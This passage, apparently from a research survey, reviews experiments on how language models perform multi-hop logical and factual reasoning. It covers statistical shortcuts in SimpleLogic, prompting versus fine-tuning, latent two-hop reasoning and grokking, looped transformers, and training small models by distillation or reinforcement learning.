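If all three conditions hold, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If any fails, *s* is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the result is 0. In layer 2 of the example, "brave" has no mark yet, so the rule for "witty" gives 0. In layer 3 it gives 1. Because the result is always exactly 0 or 1, copying errors don't build up from layer to layer.

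Zhang and colleagues programmed this into the standard 12-layer BERT, which then solved every problem up to depth ten. SimpleLogic stops at depth six, so if a trained BERT fails on it, the cause must be its training rather than a lack of capacity.

### Two samples of the same problems

Picking uniformly from all possible problems would be useless, since more than 99.99% of them have 30 predicates and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods. Rule-priority sampling (RP) randomly chooses the numbers of predicates, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then computes the answer. Label-priority sampling (LP) first assigns each predicate a truth value, and then draws random facts and rules that agree with those values. Either method can produce any possible problem.

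They drew 560,000 problems with each method, spread evenly over the seven depths, and trained a BERT on each set. They also trained one on a mixture and tested it on a third set, LP*, which is LP with a small change that tends to give statements more alternative proofs. The table shows accuracy (%) at each depth.

| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, tested on LP* |
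| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

Each model did very well on the kind of sample it was trained on and much worse on another. Training on both kinds didn't solve the problem, since accuracy on LP* fell to 55.2% at depth six. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the RP and LP experiments and found the same pattern.

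The LP model's accuracy on RP problems rises from 53.0% to 69.2% as the problems get deeper, but probably not because the model reasons better. Enström and colleagues' breakdown of the RP test data implies that about 35% of the answers are "false" at depth two and 76% at depth six, so always answering "false" would beat the model at depth six.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That is right if reasoning means applying the rules at every depth in the problem space. But the RP model correctly answered at least 99.3% of LP problems at each depth up to two and 96.0% at depth three, which would be very hard without some inference. It may have learned to apply the rules for two or three rounds and relied on something else for longer chains.

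### What the number of rules gives away

Very simple properties of a problem can help predict its answer. The answer is "true" for 49.9% of RP problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model that only counted rules would do much better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues call such a property a statistical feature, meaning any measurable property of a problem that correlates strongly with its answer. The logic itself makes the number of rules a statistical feature. Adding a rule can allow more conclusions about Alice but can never undo a proof, so more rules make any given statement more likely to be true. (This requires a logic without "not". In Nora's puzzle under the closed-world assumption, adding the fact that Omar is kind would block Rule D and so remove a conclusion.) More facts have a similar effect. Longer rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions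 is harder to trigger than a rule with one.

These features mislead a model when the sampling changes, because their correlation with the answer can reverse. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, found this in their own RP and LP data. The number of rules per fact had a correlation of +0.44 with a "true" answer in LP but −0.14 in RP, and the number of facts had a correlation of −0.17 in LP but +0.12 in RP.

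To check that BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of RP by discarding problems until about half the answers were "true" at every rule count up to 80. The BERT trained on ordinary RP scored 95.5% on ordinary RP at depth six but 88.3% on the balanced version. Training on the balanced version instead raised accuracy on LP at depth six from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the errors remained.

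Removing the correlations between several properties and the answer at once quickly requires sampling many more problems. If a share *p* of the problems with some property have the answer "true", a balanced set of the same size requires sampling at least 0.5/(1 − *p*) times as many problems. Zhang and colleagues worked this out for one group of RP problems.

| RP problems with | Answers that are "true" (%) | Sampling needed |
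| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 facts | 90.8 | 5.5 times |
| and 2.65 to 2.75 predicates per rule on average | 97.5 | 20 times |
| and 58 rules | 99.1 | 55.6 times |

Always answering "true" in the last group would be right 99.1% of the time without any logic. The average in the second row counts each fact as a rule with one predicate. There may be any number of other features, including combinations too complicated to name, so nobody can list them all and balance the data for each.

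This can happen even when the training sample can contain any problem in the space, as György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. Suppose a model has to learn either whether one 32-bit number is greater than another or whether it is greater than or equal to it. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one random pair in 4.3 billion. A model trained on a million random pairs will probably never see an equal pair, however good its average score. They prove that with fewer than about two billion pairs, any learning method has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on one of the two rules.

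György and colleagues report that Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, started a transformer with weights that solved a logic problem exactly. He found that further training on examples of the same problem could destroy the solution.

### Training on single steps

BERT had to answer each problem in one pass in these experiments. Enström and colleagues tested whether training on proofs would remove the reliance on statistical features. They used BART, a model about the size of BERT that can also write text, in two ways. WP-BART writes a whole proof followed by the answer. SIP-BART writes only the next rule to apply, and a conventional program checks that the rule's conditions are met. If they are, the program adds the rule's conclusion to the facts and gives the updated problem back to BART. If not, it rejects the rule and prompts BART again. This continues until BART outputs "true"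 or "false".

They trained each system on RP, LP or the balanced RP and tested it on all three. The table shows accuracy over all depths for some of the nine combinations.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, answer only (%) | WP-BART, whole proof (%) | SIP-BART, one step at a time (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP | RP | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| RP | LP | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| LP | LP | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
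| LP | RP | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |

SIP-BART scored at least 99.8% in all nine combinations, and the lowest score at any single depth was 99.25%. This agrees with Tafjord and colleagues' result on ProofWriter, where the step-by-step model also did much better on problems unlike its training data.

SIP-BART has an easier job than BERT, though. The program keeps track of the facts, and BART only has to find a rule whose conditions are among them. BART doesn't need to plan, which was GPT-3's main weakness on PrOntoQA, because it can use any applicable rule, and an unnecessary step only adds time. Enström and colleagues also didn't test SIP-BART on LP*, the set on which the BERT trained on both samples failed.

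The few remaining errors have little to do with the number of rules. Up to 0.9% of SIP-BART's proofs contained a faulty step. Sometimes BART left out one of a rule's conditions, or replaced a word with a synonym, writing "courageous" for "fearless". In one case it proved that Alice was adorable and stopped, although the question was whether she was cute. BART had learned from ordinary text that these words are nearly interchangeable, but SimpleLogic treats them as distinct.

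WP-BART is a weak test of Enström and colleagues' conclusion that training on whole proofs isn't sufficient. Even when trained on RP, it scored only 84.3% on RP problems of depth zero, which only require finding the statement among the facts. György and colleagues got a much better result from whole proofs by training a model on RP to write out forward chaining, repeating the full list of known facts after each step. Its accuracy was 100% on RP and 99.9% on LP. So a separate program isn't necessary if the written steps are in a form the model can follow. György and colleagues still count 99.9% as a failure, because their standard is a model that is right on every possible problem.

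### Better answers without written steps

Vompa and Tammet asked whether better training could also fix models that give only an answer. They trained small transformers from scratch on RP problems up to depth six, using symbols instead of English and labelling each one as a fact, a condition or a conclusion. Their most basic eight-layer network scored 87.9% on RP and 56.8% on LP.

To weaken the statistical features, they added an altered copy of each problem with the opposite answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues had discarded problems. For example, they might remove a rule that a proof needs and add another with the same conclusion but conditions that can't be proved. This only doubles the size of the data, and it cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer in RP from 0.28 to 0.02. But the answer still had a correlation of 0.13 with how often the statement appears as the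 conclusion of a rule.

Adding these copies to the plainest network's training lowered its accuracy on RP from 87.9% to 55.7%, barely above chance, so its earlier score must have depended heavily on the features. The altered copies helped only after Vompa and Tammet also trained the network to write out proofs. They also let the network use the whole problem when processing each part of it, as BERT does. With all three changes, the eight-layer network scored 85.7% on LP and 96.9% on LP* when it gave only an answer.

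Adding layers then closed most of the remaining gap. The table gives accuracy on LP for networks trained with all three changes. The last two columns cover depths greater than any in training.

| Layers | Answer only, depth 0–6 (%) | With steps, depth 0–6 (%) | Answer only, depth 7–12 (%) | With steps, depth 7–12 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
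| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to show that eight layers are enough for depth six. The trained networks needed several times as many layers to become reliable, so they had learned a much less efficient method. Adding layers also didn't help when the training left out the written proofs. An eight-layer network scored 65.6% on LP, compared with 53.9% for 16 layers and 61.6% for 32. Training on written proofs therefore improved the answers even when the network wrote no proofs during the test.

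### Whether prompted models lean on cues too

A prompted model hasn't trained on RP or LP, so it can't have learned from them how the number of rules relates to the answer. Vompa and Tammet gave both kinds of problem, up to depth six, to several open models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models gave only an answer, they scored about 50% on LP from depth two onwards and less than 70% on RP beyond depth two. When it wrote out its steps, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored above 90% on both. Its accuracy was lower than SIP-BART's, but it held up across the two samples without training on either.

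Prompted models do take other kinds of shortcuts. Without examples, GPT-4 answered "unknown" to most of the deeper questions in DELTA, and PaLM often made up a convenient rule on ProofWriter. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5, whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Longer lists are harder to satisfy, so the number of conditions predicts the answer, much as the number of rules does in SimpleLogic. Most of the models didn't use even that cue and usually answered "satisfiable", including on lists so long that almost none could be satisfied.

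Ordinary accuracy can hide this habit, so the researchers paired each unsatisfiable list with a satisfiable one that differed by a single small edit, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. Always answering "satisfiable" gets half the lists right but no pairs, and guessing at random gets 25% of pairs. On lists with 25 or more variables, the models without built-in reasoning typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right. GPT-5 got 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, though only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs finished in time.

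Some of the gap between the models may come from the prompt, which asked for a step-by-step method but also told the models to output only their results. A reasoning model can still work through the problem before replying, but other models may have had to answer with little or no written reasoning. The task is also much harder than SimpleLogic, because it can require trying many combinations of values. Lists with two options per condition are closer to SimpleLogic, since "*x* or *y*" means "if not *x*, then *y*". On those, GPT-5 stayed accurate up to 50 variables, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did much worse as the lists grew.

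## Two-hop facts: in the prompt, or stored in the weights

Most of the comparisons so far are between different models. A cleaner comparison gives one model the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with a Google model in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The model usually drew more conclusions from facts in its prompt than from the same facts learned by fine-tuning.

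LoGiPT and DeBERTa were fine-tuned to solve a kind of puzzle, and each test question supplied new facts. Lampinen and colleagues instead trained the facts into the weights and then tested whether the model could combine them.

### One model and the same facts

The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to learn facts it couldn't already know, so most of the data used nonsense words or fictional people.

| Data | What the model learned from | What the test asked for | Result |
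| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrities | 3,600 short descriptions of fictional people | The name that fits a description | Prompt nearly perfect, fine-tuning near 0% |
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | The same comparison reversed | Prompt better, by less |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | The conclusion, out of six options | Prompt much better |
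| Invented world | 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animal and object | Reversals, syllogisms and other inferences | Prompt moderately better |

For the prompted tests, the researchers put the whole training set in the prompt, or a random eighth of it when the set was large. The documents in the large sets overlapped, and very long prompts lowered the scores. The prompted model therefore never had more information than the fine-tuned one. The researchers only compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, so its advantage can't have come from writing out a chain of thought.

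The celebrity result is the most extreme. For some of the people, the training sentences always gave the name first and the description second. The test gave the description and four names to choose from. Guessing would score 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

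The syllogisms are closer to multi-hop inference. Fine-tuning beat chance on them, perhaps because word association sometimes points to the right conclusion. A model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may favour "All X include Z" through word association alone. The same association misleads the model if "some" replaces "all".

### Where the prompt's advantage shrank

For some categories in the invented world, the training articles stated only which larger category they belonged to, so the model had to infer everything else about them. It did badly with either method, and having the articles in the prompt helped very little.

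Fine-tuned models could reverse some facts about the invented world, unlike those about the celebrities. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can also use the wings to connect eagles with birds.

Model size also mattered. On some tests, including the syllogisms, Flash-8B, a smaller version of the model, did worse with the facts in its prompt than with fine-tuning. Unfamiliar words also seem to hurt prompting, since the prompted score on the celebrity test fell a lot when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense. In preliminary tests on an invented procedure for rewriting formulas, prompting was better with few examples, but its score stayed flat as the number of examples grew, while the fine-tuned score kept rising.

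All of these results come from two sizes of one model family, Gemini. The reversal failure in fine-tuned models has also been found in other families, so the main result probably isn't specific to Gemini.

### Adding the inferences to the training data

Because the model could draw the conclusions when the facts were in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it do so before fine-tuning and added the results to the original training data. In one prompt, they asked for rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence. In another, they gave the model the whole training set and one document from it, and asked for everything that followed from that document given the rest. They usually made each sentence of the combined data a separate training example.

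After this, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting on the celebrities, and better on many of the other tests. It also helped the smaller model. The extra computing happens before training, and the trained model can answer without a long prompt. The original text already implied every valid inference, so plain fine-tuning had failed because the conclusions weren't written out, not because information was missing.

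### The bridge entity

Most of what a language model knows comes from pre-training, and a question can require it to combine two facts learned there. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, whose mother is Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. A model that doesn't write out its steps has to do both lookups internally.

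A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined the two facts. It may have read a sentence that links "Superstition" directly to Lula, or guessed an answer that is common for such questions. Researchers therefore drop questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text, as well as questions that a model can get right by guessing from part of the wording.

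On a 2024 question set that excluded both, the best models combined facts they knew separately in only about 8% of cases. The rate was 80% when the bridge entity was a country and 5% when it was a year. The models did far better when they could write out their steps.

Yang and colleagues looked for the two hops inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they changed a prompt, for example from the singer of "Thriller" to the singer of "Superstition", and checked whether the model's internal state moved towards the name Stevie Wonder. For the second, they pushed the internal state further towards that name and checked whether the output became more like the model's output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance would give 50% on either test. The table gives the share of prompts that passed at the best layer.

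| Parameters | First hop (%) | Second hop (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 71 | 64 |
| 13 billion | 72 | 65 |
| 70 billion | 78 | 61 |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold improved the first hop but not the second. The percentages measure how often an effect appeared, however small, not how often the model answered correctly. Yang and colleagues also tracked one layer at a time, so they may have missed reasoning spread over several layers.

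### Facts learned in separate documents

Pre-training data is too large to search thoroughly for shortcuts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without reasoning steps, which gave the models plenty of practice at combining facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models trained only on the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and first saw the two-hop question in the test.

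The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without writing out the steps, they scored at chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure answer probabilities, the right answer was no more probable than an answer taken at random from another question.

One possible cause is that a transformer goes through its layers only once, from first to last, so it can't use the second fact if that fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would still be in a workable order, and accuracy would be near 50% rather than near zero. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training first-hop facts into the lower layers and second-hop facts into the middle ones, but it didn't help. They also trained Llama to represent the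 bridge entity at one of its middle layers, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

Three changes did produce right answers without written steps:

- Training on both facts in the same document. The model can then learn to associate Russ with Showing directly, so this may not involve two lookups.

- Putting both facts in the prompt, among ten unrelated pairs, with no fine-tuning. This agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' results.

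- Inventing only the first fact. The model learned, for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of Scala, which it knew from pre-training.

In the last case, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the questions correctly. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so combining them perfectly would have given a score of roughly 65%, about three times as high. No document could have linked the fictional woman to the creator of Scala, so the correct answers are good evidence of real two-hop reasoning.

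Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal form of "Hay" that works as an output may not work as an input. If the model writes the name down, it then receives it as ordinary input, which solves the problem. The researchers were surprised that Llama succeeded with one invented fact and one real one, and left the explanation to later work.

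### Training far past the point of fitting the data

A model can learn to combine stored facts if it trains for long enough and on enough combined facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random relations to others, for a total of 40,000 facts. The models trained on every fact individually, and also on many two-hop combinations of 38,000 of them (the practised facts). The other 2,000 (the isolated facts) appeared only on their own.

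Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, or weight updates. By then, the model had got at most 9.2% of new combinations of practised facts right. With around 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. On combinations of isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

The proportion of two-hop facts in training determined how long the delay lasted. The run above used 7.2 two-hop facts for every practised fact. With 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Making the artificial world bigger while keeping the proportion fixed changed little.

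To find out what the network had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. They also converted internal states into the words they were closest to producing. Using both methods, they found a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a particular computation. Given the input "Barack, wife, born in", the circuit works as follows.

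1. The layers up to the fifth look up Barack's wife. The network now holds "Michelle" at the position of the word "wife", and still holds "born in" at the last position.

2. The layers after the fifth combine "Michelle" with "born in" and look up the year, 1964.

Before grokking, the model mostly memorised each two-hop answer separately, which meant storing about 314,000 single and two-hop facts in total. The circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which over time favours the solution that stores fewer facts. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, as expected if this explanation is right.

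The circuit also explains the failure on isolated facts. Training never used these facts as a second hop, so it did not push the model to store a copy of them in its upper layers. The model could find the bridge entity but had no copy of the second fact to look up there. When the task is to compare two people's ages, the circuit looks up both facts at the same time in the lower layers and compares them in the upper layers. No second copy is necessary, and the model handled isolated facts well.

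### A small transformer against GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro

Wang and colleagues also gave a harder version of the comparison task to a small transformer and to two large prompted models. Suppose the question is whether Ann is older than Ben, and neither age is stated. The facts do include that Ann is older than Cora, who is 40, and that Ben is younger than Dev, who is 35, so Ann must be older. Finding Cora and Dev is difficult because each person in a question appears in more than 50 facts on average, and each useful go-between in more than 900.

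The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro either all the relevant facts (about 28,200) or a selection of about 5,400 that included enough to settle the answer. GPT-4-Turbo's input limit allowed only the smaller selection. The three possible answers (older, younger or the same) were equally common, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| System | Answer only (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
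| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all facts | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, selected facts | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, selected facts | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Small transformer, trained on the facts | 99.3 | |

The scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions. On a test that size, chance can move a score near 33% by about 7.5 points, so no prompted result is clearly better than guessing. Gemini scored so low with a chain of thought because it often wrongly concluded that the facts didn't settle the question, including in 70.7% of its replies when it had all the facts. Most of the chains that reached the right answer contained invented facts or faulty logic.

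During training, the small transformer had seen many comparisons involving Ann and Ben, worked out most of the unstated ages from them, and stored those too. At test time it only had to look up two values and compare them, whereas Gemini had to search through the facts for every question. The 99.3% therefore shows how much a network can compress into its weights, but it is a poor guide to which approach reasons better on new material. The small transformer can answer questions only about the entities it trained on, while a prompted model can take in new facts immediately. Current reasoning models would probably also search better than the two 2024 models.

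This result may not contradict Lampinen and colleagues' finding that prompting works better, because the small transformer's training data contained many conclusions as well as basic facts. Their remedy is to add such conclusions to fine-tuning data.

### Why the second hop fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the two-hop experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) and separated the cases where only one of the two facts was isolated. They then tried a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same four layers twice instead of through eight different ones. The last column is for a looped model trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata, a public database.

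| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped (%) | Looped, natural language (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 97 | 98 |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97 | 79 |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84 | 66 |

Whether the standard transformer can succeed depends only on the second fact. When it is trained on a single fact such as "Michelle, born in", the lower layers find 1964 by themselves, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. The upper layers are therefore never trained to take "Michelle" and "born in" as internal states and look up the year. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the upper layers extra training on isolated facts, presented as internal states, with no two-hop questions. Scores on the failing cases rose substantially.

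Looping solves the same problem without extra training, because the layers that look up the first fact also look up the second. The bridge entity then has to take a form that those layers can use as input. Zhang and colleagues compared the internal state for the bridge entity with the state the network forms when it reads that entity as a word. The similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the standard model. This supports Balesni and colleagues' idea that the bridge entity has one form as an output and another as an input.

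This may also explain the result that puzzled them. In their successful case, the invented fact came first and the real fact second. During pre-training on ordinary text, a model has probably had many chances to use a fact about Scala as a second hop, but almost none to use a fact invented for fine-tuning that way. If this explanation is right, the reverse order, with a real fact first and an invented one second, should fail, but they didn't test it.

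Looping a model's layers doesn't solve the problem for facts learned later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took transformers that reuse their layers and had already learned two-hop reasoning, and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts. When a new fact was the first hop, the models answered two-hop questions almost at once. When it was the second hop, they found the bridge entity but still failed until they had much more training or many more examples that used the new facts. A model fine-tuned on a news item is therefore likely to repeat the item more reliably than it reasons with it.

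He and colleagues also question whether the long training is worthwhile. When they added two-hop questions that used each isolated fact in both positions, the model formed the same circuit within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million without them. When they added questions that used isolated facts only in the second position, accuracy rose suddenly late in training, which looked like grokking, but the model wasn't finding the bridge entity to reach its answers. Models trained this way couldn't combine new facts with old ones at all. A grokking curve alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason in steps.

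In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on latent reasoning over two, three and four hops. The amount of training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

### Answers without written steps in 2026

Frontier models have improved a lot at latent reasoning since the 8% result of 2024. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, required models to answer immediately on questions that combine well-known but largely unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

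GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, about the same as the best models in 2024. The table shows two newer models, with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question).

| Model | Two hops (%) | Two hops, filler (%) | Three hops (%) | Three hops, filler (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

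The filler gives the model extra computation but no content, like the row of dots that barely helped LaMDA in Wei and colleagues' 2022 test. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

Gemini 3 Pro doesn't let users turn its reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have inflated its scores, though he puts the chance of a large effect at a bit less than 10%. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score with filler rose from 31% to 52%.

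He also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the facts in the prompt, giving it a table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. Opus 4.5 had done worse than Opus 4 at recalling and combining facts. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, it got every two-hop and three-hop question right, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, still without written steps. Finding matching entries in tables is easier than recalling facts, but Opus 4.5 could evidently carry out several steps in sequence without writing them down, and the main difficulty was recalling the facts from its weights in the right order.

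Parallel lookups are easier too, as they were for Wang and colleagues' small transformers. Opus 4.5 was right 85.1% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 91.5% when asked to add an element's atomic number to a person's age at death.

The newest results are less systematic. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) gave 24 questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, at least 20 times each. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One question starts from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and then name the element with that atomic number. The table shows the results as the question identified the city less and less directly.

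| How the question identifies the city | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 30 | 100 |
| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 0 | 70 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 4 | 62 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 0 | 20 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. Each percentage comes from repeating a single question, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question. The 24 questions are too few to give a general score, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one.

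Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suspects that looping is why it does so well. Small-scale experiments by Zhang and colleagues make that plausible, since looping lets a model look up facts in the same layers a second time. But Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, not to the loop. Testing the idea would require two models of the same size and training, one with the loop and one without.

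## Small models trained to write out their reasoning

Writing down the result of the first hop makes the second much easier, but in 2022, prompting small models to do this usually made them less accurate. Researchers have since used two methods to train small models to write out the steps. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce steps that a larger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own steps, and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer.

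### Learning from a larger model's steps

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early success. Its two-stage method used the 540-billion-parameter PaLM as the teacher and T5 models as the students.

1. A prompt with a few worked examples gets PaLM to write its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. Suppose Jesse has 16 square feet of carpet for a room of 11 by 15 feet and wants to know how much more she needs. The reasoning would be that area is length times width, so the answer is 11 × 15 − 16.

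2. T5 then trains on two jobs. If the input starts with one marker, T5 has to give the answer. If it starts with another, T5 has to write PaLM's reasoning.

The training minimises *L*(answer) + *λL*(reasoning). Each *L* is larger when T5 assigns a lower probability to the correct text, and *λ* sets how much the reasoning counts. At test time T5 gives only the answer, so the reasoning is used only in training. Vompa and Tammet saw a similar effect on SimpleLogic, where training on proofs improved a network's answers even when it wrote no proofs.

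Hsieh and colleagues used two sets of natural language inference questions (judging whether one sentence follows from another), one set of common sense questions and one of arithmetic questions. With human-written answers to train on, the distilled T5 models beat prompted PaLM on all four. On one set, a T5 with 770 million parameters did so with 80% of the training data, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same model struggled to match PaLM with all of it. The amount of data saved by training on reasoning steps varied widely by task. To match ordinary fine-tuning, a distilled T5 with 220 million parameters needed an eighth of the data on one of the inference sets and four fifths of it on the arithmetic set.

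A student can beat its teacher here because it also learns from the human answers, which PaLM was not given. When Hsieh and colleagues trained T5 on PaLM's answers instead, only the 11-billion-parameter version beat PaLM. Questions about two sentences rarely need a long chain of reasoning, so the result is better evidence about how to teach a small model than about multi-hop inference.

Later gains have been less consistent. In *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*, Do, Doddipatla and Knill (2025) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to match the next-token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter one, with and without worked steps in the training text. They then tested the smaller model on 27 hard tasks, three of which involve putting objects in order from a list of clues, a kind of multi-hop inference.

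| Task | Guessing (%) | Student before (%) | Distilled without steps (%) | Distilled with steps (%) | Teacher (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering 3 objects | 33.3 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 54.0 |
| Ordering 5 objects | 20.0 | 11.6 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| Ordering 7 objects | 14.3 | 4.4 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 32.4 |
| Average of all 27 tasks | | 17.8 | 23.1 | 24.4 | 47.4 |

After distillation, the student still did no better than guessing on any of the ordering tasks. Much of its improvement there may come from learning to give answers in the required form. The reasoning steps themselves added 1.3 points to the average, about what chance could produce on some 6,500 questions. Do and colleagues also reported the best of the 20 model versions saved during each training run, which inflates the scores in both distilled columns.

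### Rewarding chains that end in the right answer

Unlike distillation, which needs a teacher model that can already do the task, reinforcement learning needs only questions whose answers a program can check.

1. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question. Some randomness in the choice of words makes them differ.

2. A program compares each final answer with the right one and gives the chain a reward, say 1 or 0.

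3. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that chains with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO, a common version, measures "above average" by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If a model writes four chains about Nora and only one reaches the right answer, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right chain gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every chain gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The training questions therefore can't be too easy or too hard for the model.

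Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can teach a model step-by-step reasoning without showing it a correct chain. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), models trained only with this method did about as well on the maths problems of GSM8K as models trained on worked solutions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that such rewards are enough to teach one-layer transformers a graph-traversal task that they can't do without writing out steps, provided that the training data is of the right kind.

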